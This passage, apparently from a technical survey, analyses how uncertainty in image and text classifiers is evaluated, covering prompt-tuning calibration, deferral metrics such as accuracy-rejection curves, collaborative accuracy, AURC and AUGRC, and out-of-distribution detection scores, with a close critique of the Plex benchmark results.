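A single correction can also fail because a model errs in opposite directions on different classes. CLIP can classify a picture without new training by comparing the picture's features with the text features of one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and applying the softmax to the similarities. Prompt tuning replaces the opening words of these phrases with a few vectors fitted to labelled pictures, while both of CLIP's encoders stay frozen. The tuned prompt also works with the names of classes that had no pictures in training. The model has the names of these new classes and a correct answer exists, so they aren't "unknown" in the sense of open set recognition.

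Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) examined vision-language classifiers after prompt tuning on 16 images per class in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*. The classifiers were underconfident on the classes used in tuning and overconfident on new ones. A temperature below 1 would improve calibration on the tuning classes but worsen it on the new ones, and a temperature above 1 would do the reverse.

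Their remedy adds two penalties to the training loss. One uses the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes:

L_margin = −α · mean(m) + β · variance(m)

This rewards large margins and discourages margins that vary widely between pictures. On its own, it can make new classes worse. If the model's top answer is wrong, larger gaps between logits make it more confident in the mistake. The other penalty therefore keeps the tuned text features close to CLIP's original ones as a group:

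L_moment = ‖μ_tuned − μ_original‖² + ‖Σ_tuned − Σ_original‖²

Here μ is the average of the class features and Σ is their covariance matrix. Individual classes can still move, as long as the overall centre and spread stay similar. Sharifdeen and colleagues report lower ECE than competing methods on both groups of classes, across 11 datasets and seven kinds of prompt tuning, without a loss of accuracy. Unlike temperature scaling, the penalties act during training, so engineers can't apply them to a finished classifier.

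How a suite reports results for classes used in tuning and for new classes is important, because pooling them can hide miscalibration. Suppose a classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, and is right on 80% of pictures from the classes used in tuning and 60% of an equal number from new classes. The ECE is 10% for each group but zero when the groups are pooled, because the overall accuracy is 70%.

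## Measuring whether a model knows when to defer

A model whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones can pass doubtful cases to a person and handle the rest itself. Selective prediction tests measure how much this helps. The evaluator ranks the test inputs by the model's uncertainty, removes the most uncertain share, and then scores either the remaining inputs alone or all the inputs, assuming that a perfect reviewer answers the removed ones. Tran and colleagues found no standard metric in the literature, so Plex uses both versions.

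### Rejection and referral

If the model simply declines the removed inputs, the score is its accuracy on the rest. At a rejection rate τ, this is

A(τ) = correct predictions among the kept inputs / number of kept inputs

Plotting A(τ) against τ gives the accuracy–rejection curve. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates, which run from 0% to 99% in Plex. Random uncertainty scores would leave the curve roughly flat at the model's ordinary accuracy, while a perfect ranking would raise it to 100% as soon as τ equalled the error rate.

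Oracle collaborative accuracy instead counts every removed input as correct, because an imagined perfect reviewer (the oracle) answers it:

collaborative accuracy = (correct predictions among the kept inputs + number referred) / all inputs

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right and may refer 10, which are then counted as correct. If it would have gotten 8 of those 10 wrong, it keeps 990 inputs and gets 898 of them right, so its collaborative accuracy is (898 + 10) / 1,000 = 90.8%. Referring 10 inputs it would have gotten wrong would give the maximum of 91.0%, and referring 10 at random would give 90.1% on average.

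With a budget this small, ordinary accuracy largely determines the score. A model with 91% accuracy that referred 10 inputs at random would average 91.09%, slightly more than the 90% model could reach with perfect referrals. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) therefore reports both a "Review Efficiency" for the model's ability to collaborate and a collaborative AUROC for the whole system when moderating toxic comments. It varies the budget from 0.1% to 20% of comments.

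Real reviewers also make mistakes. If a model refers a share b of its inputs, the gain in accuracy is

gain = b × (h − a)

where h is the reviewer's accuracy on the referred inputs and a is the model's own. In the example, b is 1% and a is 20%, so a perfect reviewer adds 0.8 percentage points and a reviewer who is right 70% of the time adds 0.5. Inputs that confuse a model may well be hard for people too, so collaborative accuracy is best read as an upper limit.

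### Deferral on eye scans

For RETINA, Tran and colleagues ranked scans by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which gives the same order as confidence when there are two classes. The table shows the area under the accuracy–rejection curve for large models pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Test scans | Unextended baseline | Plex | Heteroscedastic head only | Gaussian-process head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
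| Country split, American | 96.2% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Country split, Indian | 89.5% | 90.4% | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| Severity split, ordinary | 96.3% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Severity split, severe | 94.4% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 93.6% |

Plex beats the unextended baseline on three of the four test sets, though by only 0.1 points on one of them. The heteroscedastic head alone matches or beats Plex on all four, so these results give no reason to add BatchEnsemble for this task.

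Plex gains 2.5 points on severe scans but loses 0.9 on ordinary ones. Every severe scan is positive, so Plex may lead on them because it calls more scans sight-threatening, not because its uncertainty estimates are better. That would also produce more false alarms, which would lower its score on ordinary scans. The published areas aren't enough to determine whether this is the reason.

Tran and colleagues also scored the country split with AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC measures how well the model's probabilities separate sight-threatening scans from the rest, counting only the scans the model keeps at each rejection rate. The older networks in the table are the best earlier models, trained from scratch on the scans.

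| Model | Pretraining | American scans | Indian scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older network, ensemble | None | 95.0% | 77.9% |
| Older network, single | None | 94.4% | 78.3% |
| Unextended baseline | ImageNet-21K | 94.1% | 78.3% |
| Plex | ImageNet-21K | 92.3% | 78.9% |
| Unextended baseline | JFT | 94.3% | 79.5% |
| Plex | JFT | 92.7% | 84.8% |

By this measure, the extensions made deferral worse on American scans, by 1.8 points with ImageNet-21K and 1.6 with JFT. On Indian scans, they improved it slightly with ImageNet-21K and by 5.3 points with JFT. The accuracy table alone does not reveal the worse deferral on American scans, where Plex and the baseline are about equally accurate.

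The difference may arise because healthy eyes outnumber diseased ones. At high rejection rates, a model that is most confident about healthy eyes keeps mainly those. Its accuracy then looks excellent, but AUROC depends as much on the few remaining diseased eyes as on the many healthy ones. A screening clinic worries most about diseased eyes that the model keeps and classifies as healthy, so it should also ask for the rate of missed disease among the kept scans.

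### When rejecting more inputs lowers accuracy

A useful accuracy–rejection curve keeps rising as the model refers more cases. Band and colleagues saw this on both parts of the severity split, and many of their models reached almost perfect accuracy on severe scans well before referring every scan. When the curve keeps rising, the best policy is to refer as many scans as the experts can handle.

On the Indian scans, the curves of all the Plex-era models that Tran and colleagues plotted eventually stopped rising and fell. Accuracy falls when the model is right more often on the inputs being removed than on those that stay. Suppose the model has kept its 200 most confident scans and got 180 of them right, for an accuracy of 90%. The evaluator then removes the less confident 100, of which the model got 95 right. The remaining 100 include 15 errors, three times as many as the group just removed,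 so accuracy drops to 85% on the scans the model was most confident about.

Catching those errors would require reviewing nearly every scan. The curve for American scans kept rising, so a clinic that tested the model only on familiar data would have had no warning. The area under the curve also hides the problem, because it averages the falling part of the curve with the rest.

However, the curve is noisy at high referral rates. When 99% of the 2,929 Indian scans are referred, only 29 remain, and each error among them changes accuracy by more than three points. A suite should publish the whole curve with error bars and mark the range of referral rates that a clinic could handle.

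### Deferral on text

For text, Tran and colleagues used collaborative AUROC on the two-class tasks (MNLI and toxic comments) and collaborative accuracy on NaLUE. The table gives results for the base-sized T5. The last column shows results for a deep ensemble whose members have Gaussian-process heads.

| Test set | Unextended baseline | Monte Carlo dropout | Plex | Gaussian-process ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
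| MNLI | 0.961 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| MNLI-mismatched | 0.959 | 0.972 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| HANS | 0.811 | 0.831 | 0.871 | 0.885 |
| NaLUE | 0.936 | 0.932 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| NaLUE-tail | 0.862 | 0.829 | 0.856 | 0.851 |
| WikipediaTalk | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.939 |
| CivilComments | 0.860 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.852 |
| CivilCommentsIdentity | 0.831 | 0.835 | 0.826 | 0.823 |

Tran and colleagues' claim that the Gaussian-process ensemble "almost always dominates" on MNLI and NaLUE holds for MNLI and its two shifted sets, but not for NaLUE. On NaLUE, the ensemble only tied with Plex, and on the rare intents of NaLUE-tail, the unextended baseline scored best of the eight methods studied. Plex comes close to the ensemble on MNLI and takes much less compute, so it is the more practical choice there.

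Monte Carlo dropout scored highest on all three sets of toxic comments, but by small margins. Tran and colleagues suggest that when the data are very unbalanced or have noisy labels, a model needs to represent uncertainty inside the network as well as in its last layer. They mention BatchEnsemble, which also varies the inside of the network, as an example. But BatchEnsemble without a new head had the lowest score of all eight methods on both CivilComments sets (0.850 and 0.821), so the explanation is at best incomplete.

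Part of each method's lead comes from better predictions rather than better deferral. On MNLI, the Gaussian-process ensemble beat the baseline by 0.012 without deferral and by 0.014 with it. The HANS results are clearer evidence of a better uncertainty ranking. Monte Carlo dropout scored slightly lower than the baseline there without deferral (0.739 against 0.749) but higher with it (0.831 against 0.811).

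Larger models generally deferred better. On MNLI, Plex's score rose from 0.942 to 0.973 to 0.985 as the model grew from small to large. NaLUE-tail is an exception, since the baseline's score fell from 0.864 for the small model to 0.835 for the large one. The extensions also need a large enough model to be effective. The small Plex did worse than the small baseline on MNLI and much worse on HANS (0.677 against 0.747).

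### A collaborative score that ignores the budget

For images, Tran and colleagues report collaborative AUROC with a budget of 0.5%:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plex, small | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.940 |
| Plex, base | 0.991 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| Plex, large, ImageNet-21K | 0.997 | 0.970 | 0.960 |
| Plex, large, JFT | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

Budgets of 1%, 2% and 5% gave the same results, and Tran and colleagues conclude that a budget of 0.5% already shows the best the model can do with an oracle's help. That can't be true of accuracy on ImageNet. If half of the referred pictures are errors, raising the budget from 0.5% to 5% adds 2.25 percentage points, and accuracy keeps rising with the budget until the oracle has corrected every error. Since the reported score stays the same when the oracle answers ten times as many questions, it hardly measures deferral.

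It is also unclear what the score measures. Tran and colleagues note elsewhere that AUROC is not well defined for more than two classes, yet these datasets have 10, 100 and 1,000. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, describe the metric as the calibration AUROC after the evaluator sets errors on referred examples to zero. The large Plex model had a calibration AUROC of 87.7% on ImageNet. Correcting its least confident errors would lower this figure, because those are the errors that confidence already identifies. The published 0.98 therefore probably comes from a different calculation.

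In the reported table, larger models score at least as well as smaller ones, and models pretrained on JFT score higher than those pretrained on ImageNet-21K. An accuracy table would show much the same. The reported table also has no unextended baseline, so it gives no evidence of whether the extensions improve deferral on these images. Collaborative accuracy at several budgets, with the share of errors among the referrals, would have answered that question.

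### Accuracy and ranking in one number

A deferring system makes fewer undetected errors if its model makes fewer errors or if ranking inputs by uncertainty leads it to defer on more of them. The area under the accuracy–rejection curve depends on both, so a high value doesn't show which is responsible.

Calibration AUROC measures only the ranking, which seems to solve this problem, but it can't be the only measure. As Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, many uncertainty methods also change the classifier's accuracy, and a method that adds easily detected errors can raise calibration AUROC while making the system as a whole worse.

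Jaeger and colleagues give the example of ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict the probability of the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better calibration AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. To find out which method left fewer undetected errors, they used the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). Risk is the error rate among the kept inputs and coverage is the share kept, so for ordinary accuracy AURC is one minus the accuracy–rejection area. Dropout had the lower, and therefore better, AURC on both datasets. Multiplied by 1,000, it was 67.0 for dropout and 72.7 for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, and 5.23 and 5.32 on CIFAR-10.

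In a comparison of methods from several research fields over a wide range of shifts, no published method consistently beat the ordinary maximum softmax probability, with or without dropout. A suite should therefore include this baseline in any deferral test.

Two years later, Traub and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, found a flaw in AURC. They agreed that one score should combine accuracy and ranking, but argued that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. In the following example, two models each make ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident.

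| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Calibration AUROC | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy–rejection area (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Model A is more accurate than Model B and ranks its errors better, but B has the larger accuracy–rejection area because A's most confident prediction is wrong. A's accuracy is 0% when only that prediction is kept and 50% when the top two are kept, and each of these values counts as much in the average as the accuracy on all ten predictions. In general, an error at rank r out of N, where rank 1 is the most confident, adds (1/N)(1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/N) to AURC. With ten predictions, this is 0.29 at rank 1 and 0.06 at rank 6.

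The replacement that Traub and colleagues propose is the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). It divides the number of errors among the kept inputs by the number of all inputs, kept or not, and averages this over every cut-off. An error's weight then falls in equal steps from the top rank to the bottom. For a large test set,

AUGRC = (1 − R) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

where R is the calibration AUROC and acc is the accuracy. (The formula gives 0.10 and 0.165 for the two small models above.) AUGRC is also the probability that, of two randomly drawn inputs, the first is an error and has higher confidence than the second. Improving either accuracy or ranking while the other stays fixed always improves the score, which is not true of AURC.

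When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets. In one case on CIFAR-10, AURC rated a dropout-based score above a learned one that had higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking. Four of the 446 errors, all made with high confidence, caused the largest jumps in the learned score's risk curve. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may penalise a model for mistakes in the dataset. Dropout still beat ConfidNet on both CIFAR datasets under AUGRC.

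The same weakness affects Plex's RETINA results, which use the accuracy–rejection area. If the evaluator samples rejection rates from 0% to 99% in one-point steps, a single error among the most confident 1% of the Indian scans lowers the area by about 0.18 percentage points, compared with about 0.02 for an error in the middle of the ranking. Plex leads the baseline by 0.9 points on these scans. Five mislabelled scans could account for the whole lead if the baseline was highly confident about them and Plex was not. This is a realistic concern because RETINA is known to contain wrong labels.

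AUGRC still depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the uncertainty. For a model with 90% accuracy and a calibration AUROC of 0.85, one extra percentage point of accuracy improves AUGRC about as much as 2.4 points of calibration AUROC. A suite can use AUGRC to rank whole systems, but it should also report accuracy and calibration AUROC to show where differences come from. To describe the risk to a patient whose scan the model has kept, Traub and colleagues recommend the error rate among kept inputs at a particular referral rate rather than AUGRC.

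### Ties from rounding

Computers store probabilities with limited precision, which can distort the confidence ranking of a very confident model's predictions. If one of two logits exceeds the other by 18, the softmax probability is about 0.999999985, which the usual 32-bit format rounds to exactly 1. A difference of 25 also gives 1, so the two predictions tie even though their logits could still be used to rank them.

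Jaeger and colleagues found that this rounding affected 82% of a Vision Transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the model's calibration AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9% without changing its accuracy. They recommend converting the logits to 64 bits, or applying temperature scaling, before the softmax. Rounding might have contributed to the large Plex model's unexpectedly low calibration AUROC on CIFAR-10, since that model is also a highly accurate Vision Transformer.

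### From a ranking to a threshold

All these metrics let the evaluator sort the whole test set before deciding what to refer. But a clinic receives scans one at a time and has to compare each scan's score with a fixed threshold, a step that Jaeger and colleagues point out research often neglects.

The referral threshold can fail under distribution shift even when the model ranks inputs well by uncertainty. A clinic might choose a threshold that refers 5% of its usual scans to experts. If the model is less certain about scans from a new camera, the same threshold might refer 20% of them, more than the experts can review. If the model is overconfident about the new scans, the threshold might refer only 1%. A suite can test for this by setting the threshold on in-distribution validation data, applying it unchanged to each shifted set, and reporting the share of inputs referred and the error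 rate on the rest.

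## Detecting inputs from unknown classes

To test unknown-class detection, evaluators check only whether an uncertainty score separates unknown inputs from ordinary ones. They ignore the predicted label, unlike in deferral tests, because no label the model can predict is right for an unknown input.

The evaluator mixes test inputs from the known classes with inputs from unknown classes, computes a score for each, and calculates the AUROC over all pairs of one known and one unknown input. Suppose three known pictures score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and two unknown pictures score 0.30 and 0.60. The unknown picture has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Tran and colleagues use unknown examples only for evaluation, not for fine-tuning.

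### Five scores

In the table, p_k is the probability of class k, z_k is its logit, and h is the backbone's feature vector. A higher score means a more unusual input.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max_k p_k |
| Entropy | −Σ_k p_k ln p_k |
| Maximum logit | −max_k z_k |
| Mahalanobis distance | MD(h) = min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_k) |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | MD(h) − (h − μ_0)ᵀ C_0⁻¹ (h − μ_0) |

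Plex uses the maximum softmax probability by default. Entropy and the maximum logit may separate an ambiguous picture from an unknown one when this score fails to. Suppose an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes gives a photograph of a monitor on a desk logits of 10 for "desk", 10 for "monitor" and 0 for everything else. It gives a picture from an unknown class a logit of 6.9 for one class and 0 for the rest. The maximum probability is 0.49 for the known picture and 0.50 for the unknown one, so by this score the known picture looks slightly more likely to be from an unknown class. Entropy separates them correctly, with 0.9 for the known picture and 4.2 for the unknown one, because the unknown picture's remaining probability is spread over 999 classes. The maximum logit also separates them, at 10 for the known picture and 6.9 for the unknown one.

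The two distance scores use the features instead of the head. The evaluator runs the labelled training examples through the backbone and calculates the average features μ_k of each class and one covariance matrix C shared by all classes. C describes how much the features vary within a class in each direction. The distance to a class divides the squared deviation from μ_k in each direction by the variance in that direction, so a deviation of 2 counts for 2²/4 = 1 where the variance is 4 and 2²/0.25 = 16 where it is 0.25. The score is the distance to the nearest class.

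The relative version subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian, with mean μ_0 and covariance C_0, fitted to all the training features without their labels. This removes the effect of features unrelated to class. For example, if brightness has the same mean and variance in every class, being three standard deviations brighter than average adds 9 to both distances, and the subtraction cancels it.

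### Near and far unknowns

An unknown class is called near if it resembles the known data, and far otherwise. Tran and colleagues count the scenes in Places365 as near to ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs for models pretrained on JFT, using the maximum softmax probability as the detection score.

| Known and unknown data | Distance | Unextended baseline, large | Plex, large | Plex, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
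| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Far | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | Far | 0.932 | 0.938 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.929 | 0.954 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet, Places365 | Near | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.773 |

The labels "near" and "far" predict difficulty poorly. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, Plex detects the near set better (0.954) than the far one (0.938). The choice of known data makes more difference. The large models score above 0.98 on both unknown sets with ten known classes but below 0.96 with a hundred. A suite should therefore report each pair of known and unknown datasets separately, since an average over "near" or "far" sets would mix very different problems.

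Model size also matters more than the extensions do here. Going from the small to the large Plex model raises the score by 0.007 to 0.090, while adding the extensions to the large baseline raises it by 0.001 to 0.025. On Places365, the version of Plex pretrained on ImageNet-21K scores 0.842, higher than the JFT version.

### Changing the score or changing the model

In an appendix, Tran and colleagues compare all five scores on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and three of them on ImageNet against Places365.

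| Score | CIFAR-100, baseline | CIFAR-100, Plex | ImageNet, baseline | ImageNet, Plex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.929 | 0.954 | 0.828 | 0.831 |
| Entropy | 0.944 | 0.969 | 0.855 | 0.857 |
| Maximum logit | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.880 | 0.831 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.982 | 0.984 | – | – |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.965 | 0.980 | – | – |

On CIFAR-100, the baseline with the default score ranks 7.1% of pairs wrongly. Adding the Plex extensions reduces this to 4.6%, switching to the Mahalanobis distance instead reduces it to 1.8%, and making both changes reduces it to 1.6%. The extensions therefore add almost nothing once the evaluator uses the better score, and the remaining difference of 0.2 percentage points has no error bars.

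On ImageNet, replacing the softmax score with the maximum logit, which takes one line of code and no training, raises the baseline by 0.052. The extensions raise it by 0.003.

Tran and colleagues left the distance scores out of the ImageNet comparison because the computation grows with the number of classes, but this is a weak objection for a large backbone. All classes share one covariance matrix, so the evaluator can rescale a picture's features once and then compare them with the 1,000 class averages. With 1,024 features, this takes about two million multiplications per picture, while the backbone has 325 million weights and uses most of them many times.

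If a suite used only the maximum softmax probability as its score, Plex would show a gain on CIFAR-100 that a user could exceed by changing the score instead of the model. Plex also ranks first among the models in the appendix under the softmax score, but fourth under the Mahalanobis distance, behind a deep ensemble (0.987) and two simpler extensions (0.985 each).

Fixing the scores in advance is still useful because it stops engineers from choosing whichever score works best on each test set, but a suite can fix more than one. It could apply one score based on the probabilities and another based on the features to every model, including the unextended baseline. An extension that helps only under the weaker score has not made unknown inputs much easier to detect.

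### Identical results for two scores

Plex's AUROC on ImageNet is 0.831 whether inputs are scored by maximum softmax probability or maximum logit. The two scores also give the same AUROC to three decimals, on both dataset pairs, in all ten appendix rows for ensembles and models with a heteroscedastic head. The AUROCs differ only for ordinary models and models whose only extension is a Gaussian-process head.

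A likely explanation is that the "logits" in these ten rows are logarithms of averaged probabilities. The maximum logit and the maximum softmax probability are related by

max_k z_k = ln(max_k p_k) + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

The last term is large when the logits are high overall, which is the information the softmax discards. Ensembles and heteroscedastic heads both average probabilities, so neither has one natural set of logits. If the code uses ln p_k in place of logits, the exponentials sum to 1, so the last term is zero and both scores rank the inputs in the same order.

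This is an inference from the published numbers, and Tran and colleagues don't mention it. They recommend the maximum logit for single models and entropy for ensembles. If the inference is right, the maximum logit was never properly tested on ensembles, so the data don't support recommending entropy for them. The data also wouldn't show that Plex is worse than the baseline under the maximum logit, despite Plex's 0.831 against the baseline's 0.880. An evaluator could test both points by averaging the ensemble members' raw logits before taking the maximum.

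### Detection with a frozen backbone

Distance scores need no classification head, so they also work on a backbone that nobody has fine-tuned. Tran and colleagues call this zero-shot open set recognition. The formula requires labelled examples to calculate the class averages, so their description of the method as needing no training examples is true only of training the weights.

| Score and backbone | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
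|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, small | 0.596 | 0.449 | 0.670 | 0.592 |
| Mahalanobis, base | 0.797 | 0.643 | 0.733 | 0.679 |
| Mahalanobis, large | 0.717 | 0.586 | 0.716 | 0.690 |
| Mahalanobis, large, ImageNet-21K | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.864 | 0.902 |
| Relative, small | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.805 | 0.678 |
| Relative, base | 0.938 | 0.848 | 0.863 | 0.769 |
| Relative, large | 0.967 | 0.875 | 0.890 | 0.821 |
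| Relative, large, ImageNet-21K | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.915 |

For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the paper's text gives 0.933 as the best result without fine-tuning, but the table gives 0.956. The text may refer only to the relative distance, whose best value is 0.932, or one of the numbers may be a misprint. The discrepancy affects the comparison with fine-tuning, for which the text gives a best result of 0.938. If 0.956 is correct, the frozen backbone did better than any fine-tuned model with the default score, including one with a heteroscedastic head that reached 0.943.

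Tran and colleagues conclude that detection without fine-tuning comes close to detection with it, but they compare scores from two different detection methods. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the frozen ImageNet-21K backbone scores 0.915 with the relative Mahalanobis distance, while the fine-tuned model scores 0.934 with the maximum softmax probability. With the relative distance for both, the fine-tuned model scores 0.959, so the gap is more than twice as large. For the large JFT model, the relative distance gives 0.821 without fine-tuning and 0.980 with it.

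Which distance works better also depends on fine-tuning. The relative distance does better in 15 of 16 comparisons on frozen backbones, but the plain distance does better for all 14 fine-tuned models in the appendix. Fine-tuning probably suppresses features that don't help to tell the classes apart, which leaves less for the relative distance to subtract. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found a similar pattern on ImageNet. The relative distance beat the plain one in most settings, with the largest gains for models pretrained on other data but not fine-tuned on ImageNet. With the relative distance, some of these models matched or exceeded their fine-tuned versions.

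Newer backbones solve easy detection tasks almost perfectly, even without labels. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested DINOv3, a family of vision models trained on unlabelled images, using a Mahalanobis distance that needs no class labels. The average AUROC over nine detection tasks rose from 0.984 for the small model to 0.990 for the base model and 0.994 for the large one. The small and base models already had an AUROC of 1.000 on six of the tasks. Nearly all of the improvement came from one task, where the AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.970, so the average gives little indication of how the models would handle harder unknowns.

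### Chatbot requests out of scope

For chatbot requests, Tran and colleagues use the average entropy of T5-Plex's three answer tokens (sector, domain and intent) as the score:

U = (1/3)(H_1 + H_2 + H_3)

Here H_l is the entropy of the model's probabilities for token l, given the tokens before it. The published equation has a minus sign in front of the average, but the paper's definition of entropy already includes one. With the extra sign, the score would be highest for the most certain answers, and an AUROC of 0.997 would become 0.003. The reported AUROCs are close to 1, so the extra sign is almost certainly a misprint.

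| Model | Standard-OOS, AUROC | Near-OOS, AUROC | Near-OOS, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unextended baseline | 0.987 | 0.877 | 0.535 |
| Heteroscedastic head | 0.981 | 0.854 | 0.491 |
| Gaussian-process head | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.554 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.616 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.627 |
| Plex | 0.997 | 0.890 | 0.543 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.991 | 0.884 | 0.558 |
| Gaussian-process ensemble | 0.999 | 0.916 | 0.625 |

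AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. It depends on the share of flagged requests that are out of scope, so it falls quickly when a detector raises many false alarms.

Every model does well on the unrelated requests in Standard-OOS. The models differ more on Near-OOS, where Plex ranks fourth of eight by AUROC and sixth by AUPRC. BatchEnsemble without the Gaussian-process head does better on both measures, so adding the head made detection worse.

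Averaging over the tokens may be partly why Near-OOS is hard. If a request names a familiar sector and company but an unsupported intent, the model may be certain about the first two tokens and split evenly between two intents. The entropies are then 0, 0 and 0.69, which average 0.23. A supported request with an entropy of 0.25 on every token would seem more likely to be out of scope. Reporting the three entropies separately would avoid this, and would also show which part of the request the chatbot does not support.

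For larger language models, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a study of the LLaMA family in which fine-tuning on in-distribution text could improve detection. This agrees with the image results, where distances computed from fine-tuned features worked better than those from frozen ones.

### Current benchmarks for ImageNet

Much recent work follows OpenOOD, a shared protocol that fixes the known data, the unknown sets and the validation data so that detectors can be compared. Version 1.5 treats the hand-checked NINCO collection and another set, SSB-hard, as near to ImageNet. *MahaVar* (2026) used this protocol to compare 16 existing detectors with a new one, which combines the usual distance to the nearest class with the variance of the input's distances across classes. Averaged over three backbones, the new detector had the best results on both near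 sets and on two of the three far ones. So distance scores are still improving, but small gains on these sets may not carry over to harder unknowns.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a much harder test from ImageNet's labelling errors. They began with 2,597 validation pictures that a relabelling project had assigned to none of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each picture using a language model's description, a reverse image search and lists of similar ImageNet classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They accepted 655 pictures, from 522 classes, for which they could name a specific class outside ImageNet. One shows a fish called a Denison barb, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

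These pictures are hard to detect because people had already mistaken them for known classes. They were also collected in the same way as the pictures of known classes, so a detector can't identify them by photographic style.

The main measure is the false positive rate at 95% (FPR@95), which is the share of unknown pictures a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known pictures. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%. The table shows results on the new set for two fine-tuned models and for a frozen DINOv3 backbone with a trained linear head. The "++" versions scale every feature vector to the same length before fitting the distances.

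| Score | ViT-B, fine-tuned | EVA02-L, fine-tuned | DINOv3-7B, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 78.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Maximum logit | 74.4% | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.2% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 70.2% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 69.0% | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 70.5% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

The plain Mahalanobis distance is nearly useless on the frozen DINOv3 features, but the relative version with scaled features gives the lowest error of all the classifiers tested. Plex's frozen backbones show the same pattern. The frozen model's lead over EVA02 is too small to be conclusive, because with 655 pictures the 95% margin of error is almost four percentage points.

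Every combination of the eight backbones and 21 detectors accepted at least 64.4% of the unknown pictures in the new set. With its best detector, EVA02 accepted only 16.9% of the unknown pictures in NINCO. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 incoming pictures are unknown. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known pictures, the system would flag about 495 known pictures by mistake. It would also flag 83 of the unknown pictures if they are like NINCO's, but only 35 if they are like those in the new set.

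AUROC alone would have hidden much of this difficulty. EVA02's AUROC is similar on the older IN1k-OOD test set (83.3%) and the new one (84.2%), but its false positive rate is 48.2% on IN1k-OOD and 65.0% on the new set. A suite should report both metrics, since AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use.

The ranking of backbones also changes with the unknown set. With each backbone's best detector, frozen DINOv3 accepted fewer Places scenes than EVA02 (17.8% against 25.3%) but about twice as many pictures from ImageNet-OOD (38.4% against 18.8%). Four backbones with nearly the same classification accuracy (89.1% to 89.3%) had false positive rates on NINCO ranging from 24.2% to 32.0%. Tran and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.99 between pretraining performance and detection, but they compared closely related models using one score.

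These comparisons use the best detector for each dataset. That is fair for estimating how hard a dataset is but too optimistic for a system in use, because an engineer who doesn't know which unknown classes will appear can't choose the detector this way. For EVA02, seven different detectors each came first on at least one of the 15 test sets.

### Detectors that use class names

Vision-language models such as CLIP classify a picture by comparing it with class names, so they can detect unknown classes without any labelled pictures. The simplest score is again the highest softmax probability.

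A more recent approach adds negative labels, which are names of things outside the known classes. The score is the share of the total similarity that falls on the known names:

s(x) = Σ_known exp(sim/τ) / (Σ_known exp(sim/τ) + Σ_negative exp(sim/τ))

Here sim is the similarity between the picture's features and those of a name, and τ is a temperature. Suppose a picture of a coyote has a similarity of 0.27 to "dog" and 0.24 to "cat", and τ is 0.01. With only these two names, the probability of "dog" is 0.95. If the negative labels include "coyote", with a similarity of 0.29, the total probability of the two known names falls to 0.12 and the detector can reject the picture.

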